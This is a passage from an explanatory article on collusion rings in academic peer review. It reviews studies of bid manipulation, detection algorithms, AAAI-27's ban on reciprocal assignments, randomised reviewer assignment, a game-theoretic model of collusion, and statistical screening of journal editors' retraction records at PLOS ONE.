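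Eleven of the 31 bid positively on most of their partners' papers and mixed in a few positive bids on others. Nine did the same but also bid negatively on most other papers in their own field. Four arranged their bids in a circle, so that no two members bid on each other's papers. Three tried to steer their partners by bidding on the same outside papers, and two chose outside papers they expected to be unpopular. The other two had no clear plan.

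Jecmen and colleagues ran these bids through a standard optimiser. Everyone who used either of the two most common plans got at least one partner's paper. The conference's small size made this easier, because a reviewer with three partners would get one of their papers about 31% of the time even if assigned three papers at random.

They then tried three simple detectors, each of which ranked the reviewers from most to least suspicious:

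- Counting each reviewer's negative bids and subtracting the positive ones placed cheaters around the 25th percentile on average, which is better than chance but far from identifying anyone.
- Looking for pairs who had bid on each other's papers did no better than chance, partly because honest pairs often do so in a conference with 28 papers and partly because some cheaters stayed neutral on a partner's paper.
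- Looking for reviewers whose bids didn't fit the general pattern of everyone's preferences also did no better than chance.

The search for pairs did extremely well when the researchers expanded the data to 5,000 reviewers and 5,000 papers, except against circles of three or more. Much of that success comes from how they modeled the honest reviewers, who bid at random within seven broad subject areas. Two such reviewers would rarely bid on each other's papers by chance, while members of a narrow specialty at a real conference often bid on each other's papers.

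### Planting rings in bidding data

Jecmen, Shah and colleagues address that weakness in a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that starts from more realistic bids. They examine whether a conference could find a ring using only bids and authorship.

The study uses two datasets. The first, from the 2021 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, has real bids from 596 reviewers on 526 papers, though the researchers had to reconstruct each paper's authorship by sampling at random from the declared conflicts of interest. The second, S2ORC, has 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 real computer science papers, with artificial bids designed to resemble those at NeurIPS 2016. The researchers treated everyone in both datasets as honest. For AAMAS, they reasoned that colluders would have used their right to keep their bids out of the release. If some didn't, a detector that found them would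 have scored worse.

The researchers then picked authors at random, labeled them a ring and added bids among them. They varied the ring's size and its density, meaning the share of possible bids on each other's papers that members placed. A ring whose members bid on all of each other's papers is more likely to get the papers it wants but is also easier to spot.

Honest groups can be very dense. S2ORC had many groups of four authors who had each bid on every paper by the others that they were allowed to review, and AAMAS had groups of five who had made 80% of the possible bids. A ring of four could therefore look exactly like many honest groups on any measure of density inside the group.

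### How peeling works

Most of the detectors search for a dense subgraph. In one version of the study, the researchers drew an arrow from one reviewer to another if the first had bid on at least one of the second's papers. A common shortcut for finding the densest group is greedy peeling:

1. Start with all the reviewers and count each one's arrows.
2. Remove the reviewer with the fewest.
3. Recount the arrows among those who remain, and repeat until nobody is left.
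4. Score the group that existed at each stage, and report the one with the highest score.

The simplest score for a group, the number of arrows divided by the number of people, can favor a large honest group over a small ring. A ring of ten who all bid on each other's papers has 90 arrows and scores 9. An honest specialty of 200, in which each person bids on papers by ten of the others, has 2,000 arrows and scores 10, so the detector reports the specialty instead of the ring. In the study, a search based on this score kept returning far too many people.

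A different score subtracts a third of the possible arrows from the number present. The ring of ten now gets 90 − 30 = 60, and the specialty of 200 gets a large negative number. But 20 honest colleagues who placed half of their 380 possible arrows get about 190 − 127 = 63, which is higher than the ring's score. A detector has to weigh size against density because the organisers don't know how big the ring is, and any fixed weighting misses some rings.

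TellTail, a method that had caught fake followers on Twitter, compares each group with what random shuffling of the same people's links would produce. It did best on the AAMAS data, where it reliably found larger and denser rings. It missed small ones, including rings of eight to twelve people who had all bid on each other's papers, even though no honest group of that size was as dense.

### How far undetected rings got

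Jecmen and colleagues measured detection by overlap, which is the number of people on both the detector's list and the true list, divided by the number on either. A detector that named ten people, five of them from a ring of ten, would score 5 out of 15, or 33%. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best detector's overlap averaged 31% over 50 trials. That average could come from half-right lists every time or from a few complete successes among many failures. Either way, organisers who received a list wouldn't know how accurate it was.

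The researchers also ran the optimiser to measure how much the rings gained. At sizes and densities that no detector reliably caught, colluders got a partner assigned to up to 30% of their papers in AAMAS and up to 24% in S2ORC. Up to 54% of colluders in AAMAS and up to 35% in S2ORC had at least one paper reviewed by a partner.

These numbers probably understate what a real ring could do, because a ring drawn at random contains people from unrelated specialties. Its members would have low affinity scores for each other's papers, making them harder to get assigned, and few honest reasons to bid on them. Real colluders often share a field, so they would get more of the papers they wanted and be harder to detect. However, the detectors weren't allowed to use affinity scores, which could help flag bids on papers far outside a reviewer's field. Jecmen and colleagues recommend adding such data,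 and they don't claim to have shown that detection is impossible.

### CABAL, a simulated conference

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a conference with 140 reviewers and builds rings out of reviewers who share a field. Each reviewer is played by a language model given the research areas and publications of a real scientist. The 100 submissions are synthetic, and 92 of the reviewers are also authors. Reviewers bid on the 20 papers closest to their own work, and each paper gets three reviews.

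The rings have two or three members, each of whom has a paper among the other members' 20 closest. Colluders bid "Very High", the top level, on their partners' papers and bid according to their expertise on the rest. Zhou and colleagues compared every simulation with one that had the same reviewers and papers but in which everybody was honest, a comparison that is impossible at a real conference.

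In the honest version, a would-be ring member still reviewed 28–30% of the papers that the ring would have targeted, compared with 72–77% when the rings were active. An investigator who treated such a match as proof of a deal would have accused innocent people in more than a quarter of cases in the honest version.

The size of the jump depends partly on the simulation's formula, which adds twice the bid level to the affinity score. Affinity can't exceed 1, and each step from "Neutral" to "High" to "Very High" adds 2, so bids almost entirely determine who reviews what. The jump would presumably be smaller at a conference that gave bids less weight.

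Colluders assigned a partner's paper scored it about two points higher on a ten-point scale than the honest reviewers of the same paper. This gap is weak evidence of how much people inflate scores, because the instructions largely produced it. Zhou and colleagues told some rings to give the highest score they could defend, and always above 6, and told the others to give the highest score a fair expert might plausibly give. Even these subtler colluders averaged between 6.3 and 6.5, while honest reviewers of the targeted papers averaged about 4.9.

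The rest of the conference changed much less. The average score rose from 4.34 to 4.47 with 18 colluders, and to 4.72 with 47, about half of the authors. The list of the 30 top-scoring papers matched an independent grader's list about as well as before. A programme chair who watched only the overall scores would have had little reason to suspect collusion.

Zhou and colleagues then ran detectors on the bids from one simulated conference with 18 colluders in eight rings. The last column below shows how many of these 18 people each detector flagged in the honest version.

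| Detector | Bids it counted | People flagged | Colluders among them | Same people flagged when honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peeling, arrows per person | High and Very High | 89 | 16 | 17 |
| Fraudar | High and Very High | 97 | 15 | 13 |
| TellTail | High and Very High | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Peeling, arrows per person | Very High only | 35 | 8 | 2 |
| TellTail | Very High only | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2 |

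Fraudar, a method designed to catch fake product reviews, looks for groups of reviewers concentrated on the same papers. The figures for TellTail are averages over 30 runs because its search starts partly from random points.

Peeling found 16 of the 18 colluders by flagging 89 of the 140 reviewers. Flagging 89 people at random would have found about 11. Peeling also flagged 17 of the 18 when they were honest, so it found them because they worked in a crowded part of the field, not because they colluded.

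TellTail did far better when it counted only "Very High" bids. It flagged about four people, including about three colluders and at least one complete ring, but missed about 15 of the 18 colluders. Each detector reports a single group, and the colluders were spread over eight rings, so a precise detector could not have found most of them in one pass.

The stricter search also relied on knowing that the colluders would always use the highest bid. Real colluders could switch to "High" once they learned of the search, but under CABAL's formula they would then lose the paper to most honest reviewers who bid "Very High". Such a detector may therefore limit what rings gain even if it catches few of them.

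### Removing a group's reviews

Bids show only who wanted to review what. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) examine how the reviews affect a conference's results. To test a suspected group, they delete every review its members wrote and recalculate the results. They borrow this idea from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each bidder pays according to how much their presence changes the result for everyone else.

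The study measures the effect of a group's reviews in three ways. The first is how many acceptances the group would lose without its own reviews. If a conference accepts 859 papers, 20 of them from the group, and the group would have only 12 without its own reviews, those reviews account for 8 places, or 0.9% of the total. The second is how much other people's average scores rise when the group's reviews are removed, which can reveal a group that marks down its competitors. The third is how much reviewers disagree about the group's papers, since scores diverge when a partner praises a paper that an honest reviewer doubts.

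Almost any group of reviewers will change some results. The method therefore repeats each calculation for 200 random groups of the same size and flags the suspects only if at most one of those groups matches or exceeds their figure.

The main test used 2,594 submissions and their actual scores from ICLR 2021, another large machine-learning conference. Reviewers there are anonymous, so Rabinovitz and colleagues assigned them to papers at random, picked some to act as a ring and gave them 2.5 times the normal chance of reviewing each other. They then changed the members' scores according to seven strategies, from blatant to subtle. The three measures combined caught most rings of about 20 members nearly every time. Each measure missed some kinds of ring. The one for marking down competitors, for example, could not detect a ring whose members only raised each other's scores.

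False alarms stayed below 1% in this test, but the researchers assigned reviewers at random, so it left out the hardest case: honest specialists who regularly review each other's work and share a taste for it. A real specialty could have a larger effect on its own papers than a random group of the same size would, for the same reasons that CIDRE needed to account for fields. Comparing suspects with random groups from the same specialty would be a fairer test.

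Chairs also need a way to find suspects. Rabinovitz and colleagues group reviewers by research keywords and institution, then add and remove people one at a time to find the groups with the most unusual effects. People flagged by at least one of the three measures go on a broad list, and those flagged by two or more go on a narrow one. The broad list included about 80% of a planted ring, but it usually held 150 to 200 names, of which at best about 55% belonged to the ring. If the ring had ten members, at most 7% of a 150-name list could be correct. For large rings, over 90% of the names on the narrow list were correct, but it included only about a fifth of the members. The narrow list passed the method's significance test every time only when the planted ring had about 120 people, far more than the two or three in a CABAL ring.

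The method also needs an honest majority. It treats the other reviewers' scores as the standard, so if more than half the pool colludes, honest reviewers look unusual. Detection got worse when Rabinovitz and colleagues planted ten rings of 150 people each, which together could cover more than half of the 2,594 reviewers. Rings that large are unlikely at a large conference, but a weaker form of the problem can occur at a small one. In a dataset with 136 reviewers, rings soon supplied most of the reviews of their own papers, leaving too few honest scores for the measure of disagreement to work.

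Both research groups propose milder responses to a flag than punishment. Jecmen and colleagues suggest that a conference could keep flagged reviewers away from each other's papers, and that chairs should investigate by hand before going further. Similarly, Rabinovitz and colleagues say organisers could treat people on the broad list as having conflicts of interest with each other. If the flag is wrong, a reviewer just gets a different paper. But longer lists make it harder to find suitable reviewers. Separating 89 of 140 reviewers, as the peeling detector would have required in CABAL, would probably leave many papers without a reviewer who knows the subject.

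## AAAI-27 and designs that stop reviewers choosing each other

Jecmen and colleagues showed that detectors that work from bids alone do not reliably find small rings, so some conferences try to make trades harder to arrange. In August 2026, AAAI wrote to its community about its 2027 conference, AAAI-27. It had received reports, with supporting evidence, that people were making deals off the conference's platform to bid on each other's papers. AAAI published neither the evidence nor the number of people involved, and it wrote only that the discussions "may be attempting" to set up reciprocal reviews. It sent the reports to its ethics process and, without waiting for a result, changed how its software assigns reviewers.

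### The three measures at AAAI-27

AAAI treats a two-cycle differently depending on whether bids produced it.

- If two reviewers bid on each other's papers, the software may not assign both of them, in either of the two main rounds of assignment.
- If a two-cycle would arise without bids, because a field is narrow or few reviewers have time left, the software applies a heavy penalty to it.
- The programme committee audits the two-cycles that remain, looking for anomalous or unsupported scores. These include mutual-bid pairs that form later, when the organisers bring in emergency reviewers.

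A penalty lets the optimiser keep two reviewers on each other's papers when the alternatives are much worse, whereas a ban does not. Suppose two specialists would review each other's papers with a combined match score of 1.7, and the best assignment that separates them scores 1.4. A penalty of 0.2 leaves the pair in place, a penalty of 0.5 separates them, and a ban separates them however low the alternative scores. AAAI did not explain how it would treat a pair in which only one reviewer had bid.

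AAAI can do all of this without deciding who is guilty. It accepts in its letter that two-cycles can occur naturally, and an honest pair who bid on each other's papers lose only one of the two assignments. AAAI (2026) also gives papers that survive the first phase additional reviewers, who cannot see the earlier reviews until they have submitted their own. Their scores are therefore independent of what a colluder wrote, and the audit can use them for comparison. An audit of scores can still only find a review that the paper doesn't support, which might result from an agreement, leniency or carelessness.

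AAAI was due to announce its final decisions on 30 November 2026. By early December it had published no results from the audit or the ethics process.

The previous year's conference gives some idea of what the measures will do. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that penalised two-cycles arising from mutual bids. The first phase matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers. AAAI's 2025 method would have created 950 of these two-cycles, and the new method created none. The new method kept 97.2% of the highest possible match quality, and most of the loss came from other goals, such as choosing reviewers from different regions. Switching off only the two-cycle penalty in a separate test raised quality by 0.1% and brought back 197 two-cycles.

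AAAI-27's ban therefore guarantees what a penalty had already achieved in practice. AAAI-27 adds the audit and the penalty on two-cycles that nobody bid for. Honest specialists also bid on each other's papers, so the 950 pairs are not an estimate of collusion either.

### What a ban on two-cycles misses

The idea of ruling out cycles predates these letters. In *Combating Collusion Rings Is Hard but Possible*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2022) studied assignments with no short review cycles. In a review cycle, each reviewer reviews a paper by the next, and the last reviews a paper by the first. They found that the standard optimiser typically produces many short cycles, and they cite AAAI's 2021 assignment as a practical case in which avoiding them mattered.

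They also proved that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly), even in some restricted versions where the only aim is to stop authors reviewing their own or each other's papers. However, Boehmer and colleagues showed that an assignment without short cycles always exists in some realistic settings, and they built a fast approximate method that lost little quality. AAAI 2026 finished each phase of its assignment in under 30 minutes with the two-cycle penalty switched on.

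Longer cycles are harder to forbid because there are so many of them. Among 1,000 people who both write and review, there are about 500,000 possible two-cycles, 332 million possible cycles of three and 249 billion possible cycles of four. Software can ignore pairings that nobody would make, but the number of cycles still rises steeply with length. Counting longer cycles also includes a larger share of honest reviewers. In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, 7% of honest reviewers belonged to a two-cycle of bids, 12% to a cycle of up to three and 18% to a cycle of up to four.

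Three colluding reviewers can easily get around a ban on two-cycles by reviewing in a circle, because no two of them review each other. But each then receives only one inflated review, instead of the two they would get if all three reviewed each other.

A ban also does little to stop the pairs it targets. Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers and measured how often a colluding bid led to the intended assignment. Without a bid, the chance of that assignment was 0.3%.

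| What the colluders did | No defence | Two-cycle ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people bid on each other's papers | 31.2% | 25.7% |
| The same, hidden among ordinary bids | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| Members bid in a circle | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| A disguised circle that also manipulated affinity scores | 67.3% | 66.5% |

Simple arithmetic explains the first row. If each of two partners has a 31.2% chance of getting the other's paper, and the two outcomes are independent, both succeed about 10% of the time. The ban then cancels one of the two reviews, so each partner's chance falls by half of that 10%, to about 26%, which is close to the simulated figure. In the other successful cases, only one partner got the other's paper, so the ban does not apply.

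Reviewers who expect to meet again can also trade favours across conferences. Ann can inflate a review of Ben's paper at AAAI, and Ben can do the same for Ann at another conference a few months later. Neither conference then has the two reviewing each other, and the conferences would have to compare confidential records to see the exchange.

### Assigning reviewers partly by lot

Randomised assignment limits one-way favours too, because it caps the chance that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. Steven Jecmen and five co-authors proposed it in 2020. An optimiser gives each pairing of reviewer and paper a probability no higher than the cap, which the organisers choose, and the probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviews it needs. A lottery then draws the assignment so that each pairing occurs with its assigned probability.

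If two colluders arrange their bids so well that the ordinary optimiser would certainly give them each other's papers, a cap of 0.5 reduces each one's chance of getting the other's paper to at most 50%. At that maximum, if the draws are independent, both get the other's paper 25% of the time, only one does 50% of the time, and neither does 25% of the time. The expected number of favours falls from two to one. With a cap of 0.35, both succeed about 12% of the time and neither does about 42% of the time.

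Capping the probability that a reviewer gets a paper worsens the match between reviewers and papers. If a paper needs three reviews and nobody's probability can exceed 0.5, at least six reviewers must have a chance of getting it. Suppose the six best have match scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80. The ordinary optimiser picks the top three, who average 0.88, while an even lottery among the six averages 0.85, a loss of about 3%. In a narrow specialty, the fourth, fifth and sixth might score only 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, which would lower the lottery's average to 0.665, a loss of 24%. The loss therefore falls mostly on small fields, where honest two-cycles are also most common.

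According to Xing and Brian, measurements show that the 2020 method lowers match quality by 5–15%. In their own simulation, a cap of 0.35 lowered it by 3.2%. AAAI 2026 also used a randomised optimiser with a cap, and lost 2.8% of match quality in the first phase to randomisation and the conference's other goals combined. All of these figures are based on scores computed by software, so they don't show whether authors received worse reviews.

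Bids kept most of their influence at AAAI 2026 despite the lottery. Under the conference's formula, bidding "eager" raised a reviewer's text-matching score from 0.5 to 0.84, above a reviewer who scored 0.8 and hadn't bid. Cui and colleagues found that more than half of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on. A cap limits a colluder's chance of getting a particular paper, but bidding is still the best way to get it.

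Some venues have abolished bidding, including CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for computational linguistics conferences. But colluders can also manipulate the text matching used to assign reviewers, as Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2025) demonstrated in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*. They advise organisers to make the matching software more robust instead of assuming it is safe. They report that the conference platform they alerted has since added safeguards, and that one major conference has used them. A cap on each pairing also helps, since it applies whether the pairing scored highly because of a bid or because of text matching.

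### Why strangers would keep a bargain

People who recruit partners in public are often strangers, so it is not obvious why either would keep the deal. Xing and Brian model the arrangement as a four-stage game in which someone posts an invitation, the partners exchange paper IDs, each decides whether to bid on the other's paper, and each decides what to write if assigned.

The last stage determines the rest. Suppose an inflated review is worth 100 to the person whose paper receives it. Writing one costs 40 in effort, because it has to survive discussion with honest reviewers, plus an expected penalty of 10, from a 2% chance of a penalty worth 500. If both partners get each other's papers, Ann's payoffs are:

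| | Ben inflates | Ben reviews honestly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann inflates | 50 | −50 |
| Ann reviews honestly | 100 | 0 |

Ann is 50 better off reviewing honestly whatever Ben does, since the 100 depends only on his review. Raising the value of a publication to 1,000 would make her want an inflated review much more, but it would not give her any reason to write one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because Ann and Ben would both be better off if they both inflated than if they both reviewed honestly.

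The earlier steps then have no purpose either. If Ben will review honestly, Ann gains nothing by using up a bid on his paper. If nobody will bid, nobody has a reason to give a stranger a paper number that could be used as evidence, or to post an invitation to exchange numbers. In a single round among strangers who will never hear of each other again, there should be no invitations like those Xing and Brian found.

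Repeated contact changes the calculation. Ann can now refuse all further favours if Ben lets her down. By cheating, Ben keeps this round's favour and loses the later ones. Cooperation pays only if next round's expected favour, discounted for the chance that the partnership ends first, is worth at least this round's cost. Xing and Brian express this as:

δ ≥ (d × π + c) / b + s / (ρ × b)

Here δ is the weight a colluder gives to the next round, including the chance that the partnership lasts until then. d is the chance that an inflated review is detected, π is the penalty, c is the effort and b is the value of an inflated review. The last term covers the bid, where s is the value of using it on something else and ρ is the chance that it leads to the assignment.

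Xing and Brian assume that δ is 0.85, the penalty is five times the value of an inflated review and a bid is worth 2% of that value. With the 2% detection rate above and the 31.2% assignment rate from their simulation, the right-hand side is about 0.56, well below δ, so the bargain holds. If a language model writes the review and effort falls from 40 to 8, the right-hand side drops to 0.24 and the bargain holds by a wider margin. Under these assumptions, the bargain would fail only if the detection rate per inflated review reached about 8% for reviews written by hand, or about 14% for reviews written by a language model.

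No conference has measured the payoffs assumed here, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight. We can be more confident that colluders benefit when inflated reviews are easier to write, and that they are worse off when detection is more likely or penalties are heavier.

Sending a paper's number to a stranger is still risky, since the stranger might be collecting evidence. In a simulation of 20,000 people, Xing and Brian found that collusion took hold only when at least roughly 63% of those who answered an invitation were genuine. A conference could lower that share by planting informers, but Xing and Brian don't recommend this because it would deceive volunteer reviewers. AAAI instead asks members to report concerns, with specific evidence, through its ethics channel.

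### How random assignment hides a broken promise

If Ben is assigned Ann's paper, she can tell from his review whether he kept his promise. If he isn't, she can't tell whether he bid on it and lost or never bid.

Ann can end the partnership after several conferences in a row without a review from Ben. How many misses she can allow depends on how often a faithful partner succeeds. In the simulation, the strongest strategy succeeded 67.3% of the time without any defence. A faithful Ben would then miss three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so three misses are good evidence that he has stopped bidding. With a cap of 0.35, the success rate fell to 31.1%, and a faithful Ben would miss three times in a row about a third of the time.

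Ann would have to wait through seven misses to bring the risk of wrongly dropping a faithful partner below 10%. But if Ben knows she will tolerate more than five, he does better by never bidding and collecting favours until she gives up. So no number of chances both deters Ben and keeps that risk below 10%. On this reasoning, randomised assignment is worth more than its effect on the odds suggests. Xing and Brian advise conferences to publish the cap, because the lottery only makes colluders doubt each other if they know about it.

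By this argument, partnerships between ordinary pairs who simply bid on each other's papers should already have collapsed. Those pairs succeeded only 31.2% of the time with no defence, almost exactly the rate that is supposed to make enforcement impossible, yet invitations reappear every submission cycle. Real colluders may tolerate more cheating than the model allows, or check on each other in ways it leaves out, such as sending screenshots of their bids. Colleagues who trust each other have less need to check, so for them the lottery mainly lowers the odds of success.

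### What a trade gains and who pays for it

In the simulation, a pair who traded reviews raised each of their papers' chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain was largest for rings of four, at 4.8 percentage points, and shrank in larger rings because the additional members competed for the same three reviewing places and were easier to detect.

When 5% of reviewers colluded using the strongest strategy, 70 honest papers lost their places, out of about 1,500 accepted. With 10% colluding, 129 did. The mean quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations. Most papers that gained or lost a place were close to the acceptance threshold, and a rejected honest paper was usually about as good as the colluder's paper that replaced it. The loss therefore fell on the researchers whose honest papers were displaced.

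Xing and Brian also ran four kinds of detector, each set to flag no more than 5% of honest reviewers. The highest F1 score, 0.322, came from searching for two-cycles when colluding pairs hid their deals among ordinary bids. About 53% of the people this detector flagged were colluders, but it found only 23% of all colluders. Hiding the deals made it work better, because each extra bid created another chance of an accidental two-cycle with an honest author.

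The scores depend on how many honest people a conference is willing to investigate. When Xing and Brian allowed detectors to flag 10% of honest reviewers, the best score against simple pairs rose to 0.567. Against the strongest strategy, no setting they tried raised the best score above 0.228. Searching for longer cycles helped most when the longest cycle covered was the same size as the ring. Against rings of three, the score was 0.03 when the search covered only cycles of two and 0.25 when it covered cycles of up to three. It fell to 0.14 when the search covered cycles of up to four, because many more honest reviewers belonged to such cycles.

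All these results come from a simulated conference where the colluders choose their strategies well, so less careful colluders would be easier to catch. The public invitations are real, but nobody has measured how many lead to an inflated review.

### Penalties and the proof they need

The AAAI-27 call for papers lists "seeking or arranging reciprocal reviewing to inflate scores" as a punishable offence. The offence requires either explicit coordination or evidence that coordinated bidding or reviewing was not accidental. A subcommittee can impose penalties ranging from desk rejection (rejecting a paper without completing its review) to bans of several years.

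ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further in one respect. If a paper's authors abuse the reviewing process, ICML may reject every paper by any of them, including papers by senior co-authors who knew nothing about the abuse. The programme chairs set out this penalty, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. ICML's earlier *To Our Reviewers* (2025) had warned that it would not tolerate collusion, bribery or fake identities.

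Heavier penalties can partly substitute for better detection. Xing and Brian's formula multiplies the penalty by the detection rate, so doubling the penalty halves the detection rate needed to break a bargain. ICML's rule also gives the head of a laboratory a reason to ask what junior colleagues are doing. But the rule makes mistakes more harmful. If a paper has five authors and each has three other papers at the conference, one wrong finding could lead to 16 rejections, affecting co-authors with no connection to the accused.

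ICML has been willing to reject papers in bulk for an offence other than collusion. In March 2026 it announced that it had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, over reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to (ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). ICML later calculated a probability of 0.0001 that it had wrongly flagged even one review by someone bound by that rule. No collusion detector comes near that standard. Nearly half the people flagged by the best one in Xing and Brian's main comparison were honest.

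Recruitment messages are far stronger evidence than bids because they can include the terms of the trade and show who offered it. AAAI's rule covers seeking a trade as well as arranging one, so a reviewer who posts an invitation has broken it even if nobody replies.

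## Editors and reviewers who pass each other's papers at journals

Researchers had to plant or simulate the rings in the conference studies, but some journals publish the name of the editor who accepted each paper, and a few also name the reviewers, so outsiders can look for real rings. Journals also retract (formally withdraw) papers they lose confidence in, so an investigator can check years later whether the papers a suspect editor accepted were retracted.

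### What an editor controls

A journal editor usually invites a paper's reviewers, reads their reports and decides whether to publish. A colluding conference reviewer supplies only one of several scores, but a colluding editor can invite friendly reviewers and then accept the paper, and readers will assume that several independent people approved it.

PLOS ONE, a large multidisciplinary science journal, uses outside researchers as editors. These editors decide how much help to get from its staff, and authors can request a particular editor. Retraction Watch (2022) described how a group apparently exploited this system. An editor noticed that one author had submitted at least 40 manuscripts in ten months. The journal's ethics team then compared lists of authors and editors, and within a month it had identified more than 300 suspect submissions, about 100 of them already published. Authors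 often requested an editor without disclosing that they had recently worked together or shared an employer. The editors then invited reviewers who had undisclosed ties to the authors. Authors requested one editor for a quarter of the submissions, and that editor handled more than 30.

Renee Hoch of the ethics team said that one or two of these papers would not have looked so serious alone. The submissions involved more than 1,700 authors, and Hoch thought the 75% or so who appeared only once were probably not responsible. A core of 41 authors and editors had each taken part in ten or more submissions. PLOS ONE began retracting the papers in August 2022 without knowing exactly what had happened, though Hoch speculated that somebody had been selling help with publication. The three people who answered Retraction Watch's questions all disputed the retractions, and one said that nobody on the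 team had ever published with the editor.

Stronger evidence of a trade comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers and places on their author lists. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) examined a Russian mill's online offers. In some, the mill openly reserved a place on the author list for an editor of the journal. The study also identified 21 papers in journals published by MDPI that likely came from the mill. Twenty had co-authors linked to one Eastern European country, and some of those co-authors edited MDPI journals or special issues. Such an offer shows what the editor would receive, which a pattern of acceptances can't, but it doesn't prove that any particular editor took the deal.

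### Testing each editor's record

Richardson, Hong and colleagues looked for suspicious editors across all of PLOS ONE in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (PNAS, August 2025). The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702, or about one in 400. For each of the 18,329 editors who had accepted articles, the researchers counted how many the editor accepted each year and how many of those PLOS ONE later retracted.

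Their null model gives every article the same chance of retraction as any other from the same year. An editor's total number of retractions should then follow a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials whose chances of success can differ. Suppose an editor accepted 60 articles in a year with a retraction rate of 0.5% and 40 in a year with a rate of 0.1%. The expected number of retractions is 60 × 0.005 + 40 × 0.001 = 0.34. By luck alone, this editor would have two or more retractions 4.6% of the time, four or more about once in 2,500 times, and five or more about once in 39,000.

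Testing thousands of editors produces many lucky and unlucky records. If all 18,329 had accepted the same mix of articles, about 840 would have two or more retractions by chance, and seven would have four or more. Richardson and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Rank the editors by how improbable their records are under the null model, with the most improbable first.
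2. Give the editor at rank k a limit of 0.05 × k ÷ (number of editors tested).
3. Find the lowest-ranked editor whose probability is within the limit, and flag that editor and everyone ranked higher.

The test flagged 22 editors for retractions. With 18,329 editors tested, the limit for the 22nd is about one in 17,000, so the editor in the example would need five retractions to be flagged. The procedure keeps the expected share of chance results among the flagged editors to 5% or less, or about one of the 22. This guarantee covers only bad luck under the null model, so the flagged group could also include honest editors whose articles were riskier than average for some other reason.

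### What the flagged editors had in common

Richardson and colleagues ran the same test on articles that had received comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems with published papers. This flagged 33 editors, some of whom the first test had also flagged. The combined list also includes a few people because flagged editors handled their submissions unusually often. The 45 people on it made up 0.25% of PLOS ONE's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones.

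Those percentages imply that the 45 editors accepted about 3,600 articles, of which PLOS ONE retracted about 210, or one in 17. For all other editors the rate was about one in 560. The gap is partly due to selection, since the researchers picked many of the 45 because of retractions among the articles they accepted. But 25 of the 45 had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted, which is more telling because the test of editors' acceptances did not consider articles they wrote.

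The researchers then drew a network in which an arrow runs from each author to the editor who handled the paper. It contained a dense subgraph of editors who had served between 2020 and 2023 and were based at institutions in four countries. They sent most of their submissions to one another, and PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted. It is normal for an editor to handle several papers by the same author. *Quantifying the distribution of editorial power and manuscript decision bias* (2017) found that the average PLOS ONE editor had handled two or more papers by each of 5.2 authors. This group stands out because its members chose each other over the journal's many other editors.

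Quick acceptance was a weaker sign. The test flagged 88 editors for accepting too many articles within 30 days, but only seven authors sent their papers to these editors more often than chance would predict. Luís Amaral, one of the researchers, had edited for PLOS ONE and recalled that the journal at first encouraged editors to work quickly.

In the ten journals with the most retracted and criticised articles at Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, the method also flagged 53 editors for retractions, six of them at more than one journal. The researchers had no usable data on editors for the conferences of IEEE, an engineering society, so they treated each conference as one editor and flagged 84 conferences for retractions. At least seven conference series had too many papers with "tortured phrases" every year they ran. These phrases are odd substitutes for standard terms, often a sign of software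 that disguises copied text.

### How much a retraction can confirm

For the dense group, later retractions are not an independent check on the editors' judgement, because PLOS ONE retracted the articles on the basis of who had handled them. Its notices cite "concerns about authorship, competing interests, and peer review", the same wording it used in the 2022 case, which Hoch had said was not about the content of the articles at all. The same people were therefore bound to have handled many retracted articles. The result shows that the test can recover, from public records, a group that the journal's staff had found from private ones, but not that the papers were wrong.

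PubPeer comments come from outsiders and usually concern a paper's content, so they are more independent. But a critic who distrusts an editor may search every paper that editor accepted, which would again make the evidence partly circular.

Journals also have not retracted most suspect papers. Richardson and colleagues collected 29,956 suspected paper-mill products, of which journals had retracted only 28.7%. Journals had retracted 34.1% of 2,213 articles that shared duplicated images. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications reported on PubPeer, which found that journals had corrected only 21.5%. A ring would therefore pass the test if nobody had examined its papers, or if journals hadn't yet retracted them.

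The test can also wrongly flag honest editors who specialise in fields with many retractions, because paper mills favour certain subjects and the null model allows for the year of an article but not its field. Richardson and colleagues found a retraction rate of about 0.1% for research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, compared with a peak of about 4% for long noncoding RNAs, molecules that mills are thought to favour. An honest editor who accepted 100 papers in a field with a 4% rate would have five or more retractions 37% of the time. At PLOS ONE's average rate, that would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times, so the test would flag the editor. The researchers had enough data to check for this only in cell biology, the field with the most retractions in the journal, and their conclusions held there.

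Carelessness can produce the same record as collusion. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, journalists at *Nature* found that five of the editors had handled 15% of PLOS ONE's retracted articles, and reported evidence of both negligence and collusion. Richardson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether commercial paper mills or informal networks of colleagues produced the patterns. The test is a sound way to choose whose records to read first, but it can't show on its own that anyone agreed to collude.

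### The network at Frontiers

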